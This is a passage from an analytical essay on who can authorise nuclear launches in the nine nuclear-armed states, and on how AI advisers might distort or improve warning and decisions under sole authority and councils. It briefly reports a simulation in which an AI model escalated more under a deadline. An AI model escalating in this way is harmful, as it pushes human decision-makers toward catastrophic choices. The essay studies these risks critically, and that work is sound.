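The ten-minute limit comes from launch on warning, the option to fire after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Land-based missiles stand in fixed silos, so a president who waits may lose them. But the president is free to wait. The Department of Defense states that the United States "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, and the 2024 guidance requires planners to keep reducing any pressure to fire during an attack. The guidance also keeps the land-based missiles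 on daily alert, which preserves the option to launch on warning and therefore the pressure to use it.

When the president calls the military to order a strike and no missiles are on their way, officers have time to ask why he wants it. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear operations, told Knight-Boyle that whoever takes the call should "not say 'no'" but ask for more information and bring in other officials. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Only officers near the top can act as this check, since the crews in the silos don't know why the president gave the order and have to presume that it is lawful.

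### France and North Korea

A 1964 decree, reaffirmed by another in 1996, appears to give French presidents the same power. The commander of the strategic air forces acts on the president's order. A 2007 study cited by the Union of Concerned Scientists found that a decision would generally involve only the president, the head of his private military staff and the chief of the defence staff. The two officers advise him and authenticate the order, but have no vote.

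France also gives its president sole authority over nuclear weapons, although it lacked the usual American reason for doing so, which is the need to launch before incoming missiles hit. When the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed the nuclear-armed states in 2017, only the United States and Russia had early-warning systems and a launch-on-warning option. The French president's nuclear authority is part of his wide control of defence policy, which led one writer in the 1980s to call France a "nuclear monarchy".

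There is less evidence on North Korea. Analysts concluded from propaganda about nuclear and missile tests that Kim Jong Un alone can order a strike, which would be consistent with his personal rule. But propaganda shows how a government wants others to see its leader, so it is a poor guide to who would send the codes. A 2022 law also provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system, so North Korea may not rely only on sole authority. If Kim does decide alone, the danger is that he would have a strong reason to fire early on an uncertain warning, because he fears that any war would begin with an attempt to kill him or destroy his weapons.

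### Does the decision have to be fast?

Defenders of sole authority argue that one person can decide faster than several, that an elected civilian keeps control over the generals, and that an enemy cannot count on the leadership being deadlocked. Of these arguments, the one about speed shaped the American procedure, but it applies to fewer situations than the procedure might suggest.

Launching on warning matters most in a large surprise attack on the land-based missiles. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that it is relevant only when much of the rest of the force is not on alert. In a crisis, the United States could put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, and losing the silos would then matter less. Knight-Boyle points out that an enemy could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack.

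Submarines weaken the argument further. They carry most of the US nuclear weapons, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that they are virtually invulnerable at sea. They could retaliate hours or days later even if Russia destroyed every silo. But a surviving submarine still needs an order, and the Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a more important reason for haste than the loss of weapons. Sole authority adds to the time pressure that people cite to justify it, because an attack could kill the only person who can give the order, and no one could then give it until a successor took over.

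The president must also be reachable and able to identify himself. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw out the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI later recovered the card from a bin. Bill Clinton's codes were reportedly missing for months.

A limited attack leaves the president more time to decide. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists reasoned that China and North Korea had too few weapons to destroy America's ability to retaliate. China's arsenal has grown since, and *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher) says it is likely to reach a thousand weapons by 2030. The United States could still retaliate if its submarines survived, but the argument can no longer rest on China having a small force.

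A president considering first use usually has no deadline, unless he believes an enemy is about to launch and wants to destroy its missiles first. In that case he might feel as rushed as if the missiles were already flying, with only a forecast to go on. This complicates proposals to require a second official's consent for first use, because someone would still have to judge whether an attack had begun.

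First use is also when the president's own judgement matters most. Weaver considers an unprovoked launch on an ordinary day very unlikely, but sees little protection against a president "being erratic in a war". Slovic and McDermott argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the war in Iran has made that danger more pressing because President Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

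The number of limited nuclear options may soon grow. In November 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked for a classified briefing on the administration's nuclear policy review and any new tactical weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had defended such weapons in August as a way to offer the president "credible, rational nuclear options", according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. A president would most often have time to consult others when deciding on small strikes in a conventional war, but sole authority lets him skip that consultation.

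### Civilian control and deterrence

Truman's case for civilian control required only a civilian who could refuse, and a committee of elected ministers could restrain generals as well as a single executive could. Knight-Boyle's objection is specific to the United States, where the obvious second official, the defense secretary, is a presidential appointee. A secretary with a veto could block the elected commander-in-chief without having an electoral mandate, but might also be too loyal to use it. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons as long as they exist, which she means as an argument for getting rid of them.

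The deterrence argument for sole authority is that an attacker must expect retaliation, and requiring a second signature could prevent it if the officials disagreed or one of them were dead. This is a real drawback of sharing authority. But an attacker also has to fear retaliation the next day, provided that the weapons and someone with authority to use them survive. France has relied on such a threat without launch on warning. There is no historical test of how much a second signature would weaken deterrence, because nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, whatever its launch rules.

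### Informal checks in 1974 and 2021

In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and many of his advisers thought him unstable. He told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly instructed the Joint Chiefs that any emergency order from the president should first go through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

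Schlesinger had no legal power to intervene. If Nixon had given a lawful order, an officer who held it back to consult Schlesinger would have been disobeying his commander-in-chief. No order came, so nobody knows what the officers would have done.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a similar step near the end of Donald Trump's first term, when he told officers to call him if they received a nuclear order. He later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command", so he could make sure that the president heard advice but had no right to block the order.

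Such informal checks may slow down an unstable president who acts without warning, but in a real attack the extra call could use up the time needed for a warranted response. They are also of little use against a stable president with bad information, because the official who takes the call would probably be looking at the same warning.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two failures of the warning system during Carter's presidency show how much a sole executive depends on the people who brief him. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

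Another false alarm, with a different cause, occurred on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip put false digits into routine messages. Displays showed 2 incoming missiles, then 220, and the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the attack was not real. The fault recurred three days later.

Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounts in his memoir *From the Shadows* that one such alarm nearly reached Carter. The military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, called him in the middle of the night to report 220 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Accounts differ on which alarm this was, and Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story.

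Carter held sole authority throughout, but never had to use it. In effect, the duty officers and Brzezinski decided whether he would face a decision. They got it right because they could compare the displays with separate sensors. Some analysts take such episodes as proof that prompt launch is too dangerous. Others reply that a president would be unlikely to treat ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The two alarms don't settle the dispute, because the staff caught both errors before Carter had to interpret the data.

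### What an AI adviser changes

An AI adviser would join, or partly replace, the people who did that checking. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command and communications network. Dumbacher expects most of the work to involve moving from analogue to digital equipment, and thinks AI is more likely to be used in nuclear planning, intelligence analysis and early warning. Those systems supply a president's options and information about the attack. She considers the main AI risk to nuclear forces to be inaccurate information entering the command system.

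Under sole authority, a wrong recommendation needs only the president's approval. If the president's advisers have all read the same AI-generated summary, their agreement adds little evidence that the recommendation is right, but the president might mistake it for several independent opinions.

The system could also shape the decision before it reaches the president. Human planners already do this when they choose what goes into the black book, but they work under the president's guidance, with lawyers and months to think. An AI system that drafts or ranks options during a crisis could change the list in seconds, faster than anyone could review it. Where "wait for the radars" appears on the list, or whether it appears at all, could matter more than how the system ranks the strikes. In Payne's simulated crises, one model escalated far more under a deadline, so the ranking might also shift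 when time is short.

A confidence score is especially hard to question in a few minutes. Suppose warning staff examine 1,000 unexplained events a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that an AI system flags 99% of real attacks and 1 in 1,000 harmless events. It will raise about one false alarm a year and flag a real attack about once in a thousand years, so only about 0.1% of its flags will be real attacks. A president who hears that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily mistake that for a 99% chance that the flagged event is an attack.

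If a second, equally accurate sensor with independent errors reports the same thing, the chance of an attack rises to about 50%. If a political crisis had already made an attack a hundred times more likely, the same two reports would put it at 99%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a score can depend as much on someone's reading of the politics as on the sensors. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) writes that AI systems may lack such context. An officer can also count evidence twice by treating the radar as independent confirmation of a score that already includes the radar data.

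No rule requires the president to get a second opinion on any of this. The Department of Defense promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing" or carrying out his decision, but an officer who only reads the machine's score aloud might satisfy that wording.

False information could reach the president by other routes too. Dumbacher warns that fabricated images and video could distort leaders' perceptions in a crisis. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and sent residents a false missile alert. The worker's agency took 38 minutes to text a correction, longer than a Russian missile would need to reach the United States.

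### The case that better analysis buys time

The same technology could also prevent false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken part.

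A check of that last kind might have caught the changing numbers of June 1980. It would have had more difficulty with the 1979 alarm, because the false data came from a scenario that resembled an attack. A system that examined only the incoming messages might have classified them as a real attack, whereas one that also checked the original sensors would have found no sign of one. Developers can train such systems on missile tests and simulations, but no record exists of a real nuclear missile attack. Dumbacher therefore considers good training data for early warning a notable challenge.

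If better AI analysis cut three minutes from the assessment, a president with nine minutes to decide would have twelve. Dismissing a false alarm before it reached him would help more, because he would not have to decide at all. Early warning is therefore a better use of AI than advice on which strike to choose. The benefit shrinks if staff trust the system so much that they stop checking the sensors themselves. Agahi warns of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Her example, from conventional war, is the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

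An AI adviser might also correct the president. It could remind him that the radars have not confirmed the attack, that the submarines will survive, or that his chosen target is next to a city. This would help a leader who is confused or badly briefed. But a leader who has already made up his mind can ignore the AI as easily as a general, and under sole authority neither can stop him.

A president can gain time to decide by delaying retaliation as well as by getting faster analysis. Dumbacher describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose a response at once but order the military to carry it out later. If he could cancel the order in the meantime, there would be hours to discover an error in the warning. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence. Current policy already lets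 a president ride out an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. This protects against false alarms caused by people or machines, but if the warning is real, he will have let nuclear weapons hit the United States before responding.

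## Councils: several officials must concur

In a council, every required member has the right to block a decision. Riding out an attack before responding gives a sole executive more time to decide, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to stop him.

Many leaders consult colleagues without being bound by them. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of launch authority in all nine nuclear-armed states, describes Britain's tradition of collective cabinet decisions. British ministers might well meet before a launch, but under official policy only the prime minister can authorise one. The order would be valid even if every minister objected, so Britain has sole authority with consultation. In a council, a colleague's objection can block the leader's order, but few states publish whether their own rules allow this.

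### India and Pakistan

India set up its Nuclear Command Authority in 2003. Only the authority's Political Council can authorise nuclear use. The prime minister chairs the council, which reportedly includes the ministers of defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance. India has not published a voting rule. A 2014 newspaper report called the process collegiate but said the final decision would be the prime minister's. The armed forces' joint doctrine of 2017, which Lewis and Tertrais quote, describes the council as the only body empowered to decide on nuclear issues, but states that the decision to use the weapons "rests solely with the prime minister". On that wording, the prime minister has sole authority and exercises it as chair of the council.

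India's national security adviser, an official rather than a minister, may be the person best placed to stop a prime minister from releasing nuclear weapons. Vipin Narang told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the prime minister may be unable in practice to release them without the adviser, who connects the political leadership to the command that runs the nuclear forces. This power to block a release would have no known legal basis, and the adviser owes the job to the prime minister.

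Pakistan comes closer to a real vote. Its National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, had five political and four military members under a 2010 law. In 2003 officials said it would decide unanimously and that no one, not even the president, could decide alone. In 2008 Khalid Kidwai, who ran the authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, said members would decide "hopefully by consensus but at least by majority". Under majority rule, one dissenting minister can't stop a launch, and a majority could even order one that the prime minister opposes. Some accounts give the prime minister the "final vote", without explaining whether that is a veto.

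Most outside analysts expect Pakistan's army to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais base this partly on a military majority in the committee that handles nuclear use, but they count five civilians and only five officers, even including the head of the Strategic Plans Division. The political evidence is stronger. The general who created the National Command Authority had seized power in a coup, and the Union of Concerned Scientists considers the military powerful enough to make the decision whatever the formal structure.

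A constitutional amendment in late 2025 strengthened the army further. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, gains full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile. Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove him but only a simple majority to remove the prime minister. Under a bill published by the National Assembly of Pakistan, the prime minister appoints the head of a new National Strategic Command on the army chief's recommendation.

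Commentators disagree about how Pakistan's 27th Amendment changed nuclear authority. The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, an Indian commentary, concludes that the amendment centralised it fully in Munir. A commentary in Asia Times counters that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. Both can be right, because the prime minister has formal authority as chairman, while whoever commands the organisation that looks after the warheads has effective authority. The Express Tribune reported that the reform also abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs. That officer held one of the National Command Authority's four military seats, so the membership list in the 2010 law is out of date.

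### Russia's three briefcases

Under Russia's 2014 military doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a Cheget, a briefcase for sending launch orders. Outsiders don't know whether one briefcase is enough to order a launch.

Bruce Blair, an American scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 1993 that the three Soviet officials were supposed to form a "permission command" jointly and that none could issue it alone. The Russian analyst Pavel Podvig told the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2017 that the system's designers meant to prevent one person from ordering a launch, and that a first strike requires more people. Alexei Arbatov, a former member of the Russian parliament who studies strategic weapons, thinks there is too little reliable information to tell. He points out that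 the three are not equals, since the chief of the General Staff reports to the minister and the minister to the president.

Russia's three nuclear briefcases are weak evidence that three officials must agree to a launch. Lewis and Tertrais describe the briefcases as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the General Staff holds the codes. Each of the three holders could have a vote, or one could decide while the other two confirm that the order is his. Lewis and Tertrais list Russia as having no collective deliberation, and the most detailed evidence for a joint decision is about the Soviet Union. Even if all three must take part today, the president appoints the other two.

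### Israel and China

Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so no official text describes who may use them. Its basic laws require a government decision to start a war, although a 2018 law let the prime minister and defence minister order major operations alone in extreme circumstances. It is unknown whether that law affects nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais trace the nuclear arrangements to 1967 and think they require the prime minister and at least one other person, probably the defence minister. They can't say whether the second person agrees to the decision or only authenticates it. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported a longer list that included the army chief of staff and later the head of the air force. In 2010 the historian Avner Cohen inferred from Israeli habits of government that one "must presume" that no single person can activate the system.

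Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, including when Lewis and Tertrais wrote. If the rule requires only that those two offices agree, a prime minister who holds both could satisfy it alone. A state that wants two judgements has to require that two different people agree.

Chinese defence white papers place the nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission. The commission selected in 2017 had seven members, and Xi Jinping, its chairman, was the only civilian. Lewis and Tertrais infer from this that the decision would probably be his alone, perhaps after a formal consultation with the Communist Party's top committee. A 2004 Chinese military text assigns this power to a "highest command authority", which could mean the commission or its chairman. Launch brigades are believed to need separate orders from the commission and the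 military staff, but two orders that carry out one decision protect against forgery without requiring several officials to agree on it.

### Proposals to add a vote in the United States

In November 2017, after the Senate's first hearing on nuclear launch authority in 41 years, Betts and Waxman proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) that two cabinet members certify any presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have wanted Congress to decide instead, most recently in the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Representative Scott Peters's office has promoted a certification bill, and the Arms Control Association describes a plan to involve the next two people in the presidential line of succession.

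| Proposal | Whose agreement it adds | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary (the order is valid) and attorney general (it is legal) | Yes |
| Peters bill | Defense secretary, who certifies to congressional leaders | Yes |
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress, which must declare war and expressly authorise the strike | No |
| Line of succession | Vice president and speaker of the House | No |
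| Union of Concerned Scientists | Several people, possibly including congressional leaders | Not all of them |

Of Betts and Waxman's two certificates, the attorney general's requires more judgment. The defense secretary confirms that an order is valid, much as the second officer does under a two-person rule. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair explained that the attorney general would have to certify that the strike was proportionate and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. An official who has to rule out alternatives is close to judging whether the strike is wise, as a council member does.

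The effect of the Markey–Lieu bill depends largely on how it defines first use. *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2019) describes a version that counted a strike as first use unless the president had determined that an enemy had launched one first. A president who believed a false alarm could therefore have ordered a strike without Congress's approval. The 2025 text requires the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm to the president beforehand that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. It makes no exception for missiles still in flight. Read literally, it would treat launch on warning as first use and require an act of Congress, though a government lawyer might argue that a strike begins at launch.

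Blair worried about the congressional route because a war can last for years, and a president might decide late in it to use nuclear weapons. An ordinary declaration of war would not satisfy the 2025 bill, which requires a declaration that expressly authorises a nuclear strike. But a frightened Congress could grant that permission in the first week of a war, and the president would then hold it until the war ended.

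None of these proposals has become law. The first Markey–Lieu bill never left committee, and in 2017 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told reporters he saw no legislative solution, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### Objections to a second vote

*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* rejects Betts and Waxman's certificates as well as the Markey–Lieu approach. Opponents of such limits make constitutional, practical and strategic arguments.

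The constitutional argument is that Congress cannot give the president's subordinates a veto over his orders, because he is commander-in-chief. The bill's sponsors reply that Congress has the sole power to declare war and that a nuclear first strike is a major act of war. Peters's office adds that the Constitution doesn't define the commander-in-chief's powers, which leaves room for legislation. In his 2021 law article *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill argues that the case for Congress has become stronger since the Cold War. He points out that Congress already sets decision rules for covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. His draft law would make officials weigh nuclear and non-nuclear options before a strike that is not urgent. He wants this requirement in a statute because a president can waive his own rules.

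Legal limits need someone to enforce them. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran without authorisation from Congress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed eight congressional leaders days earlier, then telephoned them just before the strikes and reached seven, according to KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). He was notifying them, and did not need their consent. In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (July 2026), Finucane and Bridgeman accused the president of defying Congress and disregarding constitutional limits on war. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* notes that Congress cannot itself enforce a statute against a disobedient executive and must rely on oversight, impeachment and its control of money.

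All of those remedies take far longer than a launch. The attack on Iran was conventional, and officers might be more reluctant to carry out a nuclear order that lacked a required vote. But the voting requirement prevents a launch only if officers refuse the order, or if the member whose consent is missing holds part of a code that the weapon needs. Rudesill concedes that no law is certain to stop a determined president, but he expects a law requiring the vote to give the people who handle the weapons better grounds for resisting.

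The practical objection to requiring concurrence is that a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch on warning. Betts and Waxman avoid this problem by dropping the certificates if the United States comes under attack. That exemption would probably also apply during a convincing false alarm, because a president who saw 220 missiles on a screen would believe the attack had begun. Their proposal therefore guards against a reckless president much better than against a misinformed one. The 2025 Markey–Lieu bill offers more protection against bad information because it requires two other people to confirm the attack, although they might rely on the same warning data.

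Lewis and Tertrais find little evidence that adversaries regard the deterrents of states with collective decision-making as less credible. This does not show that adversaries regard them as equally credible, and few of those states protect allies. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to defend an ally from a conventional invasion. If Congress had to declare war beforehand, the threat would be less certain and slower to carry out, and the ally might consider building its own bomb. Requiring certification by two officials would weaken the threat less, since they could sign within minutes if they were available and agreed.

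### What Kennedy's advisers added in 1962

The best-documented deliberation in a nuclear crisis was in October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy convened a group of advisers, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and secretly taped many of its meetings. The committee advised Kennedy but had no vote in his decisions. Its deliberations are therefore evidence that discussion can help a leader who listens, but they provide little evidence about whether a veto would work.

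On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers mainly discussed air strikes. Over the following days the advisers examined the drawbacks, including that the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. If he had been forced to decide within minutes of seeing the photographs of the missile sites, he might well have ordered an attack.

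The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for the way members of a close group keep doubts to themselves because they want to agree. He thought President Kennedy's advisers avoided it in their meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although several of them had supported the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which he used as a contrasting example. Janis credited the procedure used in the 1962 meetings. Kennedy stayed away from some of them so that people would speak freely, and his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen had the job of attacking weak arguments.

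Giving more people a vote would not necessarily have made Kennedy's government more cautious. On 27 October 1962, most of his advisers opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Kennedy was willing to make the trade, and he settled the matter with a secret promise that only a few of them knew about. Under a unanimity rule, a council can only add restraint, because any member can block a strike and none can force one. Under a majority rule like the one Kidwai described, a committee could outvote a cautious chairman. The Cuba debate was mostly about conventional attack, so applying it to nuclear release is an inference.

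Discussion also couldn't supply facts that nobody in the room had. The advisers didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, or that the submarine B-59, near the blockade, carried a nuclear torpedo. They could still have misjudged an invasion after another week of debate.

### When the second vote fails

A second member can catch an error only if they notice something the first missed and are free to act on it. A president who can dismiss that member may remove that freedom. Betts and Waxman would have the attorney general issue one of their two certificates. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official in the Justice Department carried out the order the same evening. The delay would still help, because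 a president who has to replace two people in public gives everyone else time to react. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants some members whom the president can't replace, such as senior members of congressional committees, but they are harder to bring into a secure conference at short notice.

Members also have a career incentive to agree. A Chinese general on the Central Military Commission who votes against Xi risks his career, and an Indian minister who dissents would be opposing the prime minister who chose the cabinet. If the chairman speaks first, the others learn which answer is safe. Recording each member's view before the discussion or letting the most junior member speak first would help, but neither protects someone who expects to be punished afterwards.

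A council must also be able to reach all its required members in time. In January 2024 the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, was in hospital and the White House did not know for days. The episode prompted Lawfare's *Nuclear Launch Authority in Myth and Reality, with Hans Kristensen*, which discusses the defense secretary's part in nuclear launches. Under sole authority, his absence could not have invalidated an order, but it could have if his agreement had been required. Rubio's calls before the Iran strikes give a rough idea of the risk. If each of three required members independently had a seven-in-eight chance of answering in time, all three would answer only about 67% of the time. One planned set of calls is a poor guide to an emergency network, but the chance of reaching every member falls as a council grows.

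Deputies reduce that risk. India has announced alternative chains of command for retaliation, without naming the people in them. A deputy must have the same right to refuse as the absent member. Otherwise, an attack that kills the ministers would also turn the council into a sole authority.

### One AI adviser for the whole council

Suppose that three ministers must agree to a launch, and that each has a separate staff who check the warning against different sensors. A false alarm leads to a launch only if all three staffs miss it. If the ministers instead rely on one AI system and it mistakes the alarm for an attack, all three receive the same wrong assessment, supported by the same plausible reasons, so their votes are no longer independent checks on the warning.

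The votes still have some value. A minister can accept the assessment and still refuse because he thinks retaliation pointless or wants to wait for the first impact. But the council is less able to check facts, which is its main task during a false alarm.

Whoever configures a council's shared system gains influence over every vote. That person may decide which sensors the system trusts, how strong the evidence must be before it labels a launch report a "probable attack", and which options the ministers see. A biased or careless adviser to a sole executive misleads one decision-maker, but the same person configuring a council's system also misleads the people who are supposed to catch the mistake.

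A state would probably give this work to the body that already serves the council. In Pakistan that is the Strategic Plans Division, now under the army chief, so the civilian ministers could depend on the army for the assessment they are supposed to judge. In India the obvious candidate is the Executive Council, which advises the Political Council and is chaired by the national security adviser. There is no public evidence that either country uses AI for this. These bodies already influence what ministers see, but an army brief and a foreign ministry brief can contradict each other, and a single merged summary would hide the contradiction.

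### Separate systems and a machine opponent

Giving each member a different AI system would restore some independence, though perhaps less than it seems to. Systems from three companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and all may use data from the same satellite. Different sensors and separate teams of analysts would probably help more than different software.

Disagreement between systems can also be meaningless. Jensen and colleagues found that a model often changes its answer when asked again, so two ministers with identical systems could receive opposite advice and mistake random variation for a second opinion. If the council required unanimity, this randomness would block some warranted releases along with some wrongful ones.

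A cheaper safeguard is for each member to look at the evidence and write down a judgement before seeing any machine's recommendation or hearing the chairman. The member can then use the machine to catch anything they overlooked, having already formed a first impression without it. This takes time, and a member with no training in reading warning data might have little to write.

A council could also give an AI system the job that Kennedy gave to his brother and Sorensen. The system would have no career to protect, so it could contradict the chairman when no minister dared to, and it could produce objections faster than an aide. But Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which AI systems out-argued trained debaters, give reason for both hope and caution. A system ordered to oppose a launch would argue as fluently against a real warning as against a false one, and could contribute to a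 failed release. Members might also learn to ignore it because it always objects.

Giving the system a narrower task would avoid some of this. It could list the evidence the members would expect to see if the warning were false, and the checks nobody has made yet. During the false alarm of November 1979, the useful entry on such a list would have been a direct call to the satellite and radar sites. A minister can confirm in seconds whether someone has made that call, without having to judge the quality of the system's argument.

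### Whether faster briefings make councils workable

AI might also weaken the practical objection to councils by briefing several people at once in the time it now takes to brief one. How much this helps depends on how much of the available time goes to briefing. If ten minutes remain, reaching the members and confirming their identities takes four, and a human briefing takes three, the members have three minutes to decide. A one-minute AI briefing would give them five. That is a real gain, but it comes from giving every member the same summary, and the AI doesn't shorten the calls or help anyone think faster.

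Two extra minutes also matter mainly to a state that intends to launch before incoming missiles land. Lewis and Tertrais think a disarming surprise attack is so improbable for most nuclear-armed states that procedures built around it should change. They suggest that all nuclear-armed states might adopt a deliberative process. A state that stopped relying on launch on warning would give its council hours to decide, provided enough weapons and council members survived.

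A government could assemble its council early in a worsening crisis, so that its members are already connected when a warning arrives. They could stay on a secure line from different places, which would make it harder to kill them all with one strike, and software could keep them informed. An enemy could still prevent them from agreeing by cutting the line, and fear of that has led some governments to let commanders fire without waiting for the capital.

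## Distributed release: any authorised holder may decide

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised some of his senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they could not reach him. An enemy who cut the line to Washington would still have faced retaliation. But a commander who misread events could have started a nuclear war, and with the line cut, no one in Washington could have corrected him.

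### Permission, succession and mere ability

An officer far from the capital may be able to fire because the leader gave permission in advance, because authority passed to him when the leaders died or could not be reached, or because he has the weapon and no lock stops him. In the last case he has no release authority, although people often call all three delegation.

Eisenhower's instructions predelegated the use of nuclear weapons, meaning they gave commanders permission in advance. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the events that could justify a launch, including a nuclear attack on the United States, an attack on a major American force, and a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor.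 The commanders who held it included the heads of the bomber force and of the European and Atlantic commands.

Overseas, commanders could also answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The head of European Command, for example, could have used them if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks. The President and the Bomb's *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)* summarises a February 1957 version that limited commanders to as many weapons as were necessary, restricted them to military targets, and required them to report immediately to the president. The Atlantic commander's instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, included a procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack on the United States and told him to alert bomber crews that he might recall them.

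Eisenhower kept tightening the drafts because he feared that officers might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The National Security Archive's *Newly declassified documents from the Eisenhower and Johnson* describes his concern that they should not pass the authority further down without his specific approval. But Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt had given his subordinates similar authority. Felt did so because his headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and his subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

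Historians know less about how predelegation ended. President Johnson approved similar instructions in 1964, and Bruce Blair dated their withdrawal to about 1993. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed in 1998.

Each new British prime minister writes by hand a "letter of last resort" for each of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, containing instructions in case the leadership is lost. A captain opens the letter only if he has lost contact with London and has confirmed through several checks, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, that the government has been destroyed. The prime minister is thought to choose between ordering retaliation, forbidding it, telling the captain to use his own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Officials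 destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

A British missile submarine's captain receives release authority only if the prime minister's letter of last resort leaves the choice to him. If it orders retaliation, the prime minister has already made the decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing who would attack or why. The captain still has to judge whether Britain's government is gone. His submarine has no code lock that London must open, so he and his officers could physically fire without a letter.

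### What happened aboard B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 shows that the line between the authority to use a nuclear weapon and the ability to use it can be uncertain. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small explosive charges around the submarine to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew were exhausted and overheated, and had lost contact with Moscow.

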